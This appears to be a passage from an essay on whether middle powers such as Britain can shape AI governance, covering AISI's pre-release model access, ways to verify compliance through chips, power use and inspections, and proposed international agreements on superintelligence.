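The White House reversed course after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. By December AISI had a kind of access that ordinary customers do not get. It was testing OpenAI's models with their hacking safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

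This is some of the best evidence that a secondary power can influence American AI policy, because the United States first refused and then gave way. The Telegraph said Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. But the United States gave up little by agreeing, and its policy was already changing. On 9 October Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Narayan would not promise that the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan).

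Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain. That would make access less dependent on goodwill, but a company could respond by not launching a model in Britain, and the US government could still forbid companies from sharing their models.

### Whether anyone can check AI from outside

Norwegian and Swedish seismometers recorded Soviet tests whether or not Moscow agreed. Most ways of checking AI need somebody's cooperation.

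| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recording seismic waves | The place and rough size of an explosion | None from the country that tests |
| Testing a downloadable model | Most of what the model can do | None after release |
| Testing a closed model as a customer | What the model does with its safeguards on | The company's, and it can close the account |
| Testing a closed model before release | Dangerous abilities, in time to act on them | The company's and, in practice, its government's |
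| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are and how busy they may be | None for images; a utility's for detailed power data |
| Remote checks on chips | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | The owner's |
| Inspection of a data centre | What the computers are running | The host government's |

Downloadable models are the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear explosion, because outsiders can measure both. AISI found that two Chinese downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator with no access to closed models could therefore learn roughly what they were able to do half a year before, which is useful for research but too late for a warning.

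*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests locating AI chips by combining sales records, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. Satellites and power data would work best on the largest data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projects that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

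Smaller training runs would be almost impossible to detect from their power use. Scher and colleagues want to ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages half that speed would take 10²⁴ / (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 63 years, to reach the limit. A thousand such chips would take 23 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary factories and office buildings do. Even at a huge site, power use would not reliably show whether the computers were training a new model or serving customers.

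Belfield describes a remote method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, without learning what the chips are computing. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. However, the owner has to connect the chips and leave them unaltered, so Belfield expects that inspectors would eventually have to visit too. A state could still refuse remote auditing.

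Middle powers may learn most from the AI chip supply chain. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore track much of the world's new chip-making and computing capacity through companies on their own territory. They would know who could train a powerful model, but not who was training one.

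The Group of Scientific Experts ran worldwide trials long before governments were ready to ban nuclear tests, and AI researchers could do something similar. In a blind trial, the owner of a data centre would secretly alternate between training and serving customers while an outside team tried to tell which was which. If the team repeatedly told them apart, that would show that verification can work without access to the computers, at least at sites of that kind.

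Britain's influence needs a separate test. That influence would be clear if a company delayed or changed a release mainly because of AISI's findings, or if AISI kept its access the next time an American agency objected. If AISI lost access for a year and American companies and officials carried on as before, the case that testing expertise gives Britain a say would be much weaker.

### Three proposed agreements

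Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation where Scher and colleagues work, wants the United States and China to lead a halt to superintelligence development. Another proposal would have middle powers begin without either country.

| Proposal | Nuclear model | Who has to join at the start | How it puts pressure on others |
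|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | IAEA safeguards and the NPT's exchange of restraint for technology | Allied governments, then the countries that control chip supplies | No advanced chips for countries without certified regulation |
| MIRI's draft | An NPT led by two superpowers, but with limits on them too | The United States and China | Chip controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks |
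| Middle-power coalition | NPT trade controls, and a ban treaty that does not wait for the leaders | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Trade restrictions that rise to full economic isolation |

Belfield's agency would set standards for training powerful models, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the network of national testing institutes and the international AI summits. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the best chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulations.

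Afina and Lewis object that software leaves nothing solid to inspect. Belfield replies that training a model, like enriching uranium, needs expensive machines and a lot of power. His reply is convincing for the largest models. He concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers could spread training over many sites. The proposals also would not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

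The chip agreement also depends on American support, because American companies design most of the best chips. Middle powers would be the main countries seeking certification, just as countries without the bomb accepted most of the inspections under the NPT. Taiwan could in theory apply the same condition to the United States, but that is unlikely because it needs American protection.

MIRI's researchers believe superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. It would end most attempts by middle powers to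 build their own competitive models.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which might include the Netherlands or Taiwan. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly.

A country outside the agreement might build superintelligence anyway. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect such a project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members could carry out "narrow, targeted" cyber and military operations if everything else failed. This might work against a small state that needs imported chips, but it does not help if one of the two leaders refuses to join. The researchers also admit that the political will does not yet exist.

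The United States and China sent mixed signals about cooperating on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the channel would handle AI-related incidents. Within a week, Trump had dismissed calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A channel for handling incidents is far more limited than a shared ban, though the superpowers also began with limited agreements in the 1960s.

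The proposed middle-power coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of their AI services. Penalties would rise in agreed steps as a country moved closer to superintelligence. In extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research was as dangerous as an armed attack. Few governments would accept that reading of international law, and middle powers could hardly make a convincing threat of force against nuclear-armed states.

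The coalition's entry conditions are harder to meet than they look. The European Union and India together have about 21% of the world's GDP and 23% of its population, so they would barely qualify. Without India, the EU would need several other very populous countries. India has refused to join either the NPT or the comprehensive test ban, and most EU members rely on the United States for their defence.

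American retaliation is the coalition's biggest problem. Its supporters reply that if members impose penalties together, no single country bears all the losses, and that countries outside the group lose more as it grows. That would help against tariffs, but it would be less reassuring to a government that feared losing American troops or weapons. The supporters also accept that a superpower confident of reaching superintelligence might accept almost any economic loss, so the coalition would have to act early, before most governments thought the danger justified the sacrifice.

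### How the United States made its rules in late 2026

In early August the White House and leading American companies agreed on a voluntary system for government review of frontier models. The government did not publish the system's rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Allied governments could hardly comment on the rules unless officials showed them the text privately.

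On 29 September six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord refers vaguely to future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Like the accord, the main bills in Congress are national.

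There is no public evidence that a foreign government shaped the accord, though allied officials may have made suggestions in private. AISI might still affect how companies carry out the accord, because some American evaluators already use its software. Britain also wanted a more direct role. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October it was preparing to call for international regulation.

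The European Union regulates American AI companies without American consent. Its AI Act applies to those that offer models in Europe and places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The EU can do this because companies want to sell to its 450 million people, an advantage that Britain and Canada lack. But a company can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, and the EU has much less control over models that a company uses only in its American laboratories.

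There would be stronger evidence that treaties give middle powers a say if the United States and China agreed on a draft and then gave up a clause they had defended to win another country's signature, as the superpowers did over Euratom's inspectors in the NPT negotiations. A coalition of middle powers would show that it had influence if it kept its trade restrictions after the first American retaliation and a leading state then changed its policy. If Congress turned the accord into law and allied governments copied that law, middle powers would have AI rules they had no say in.
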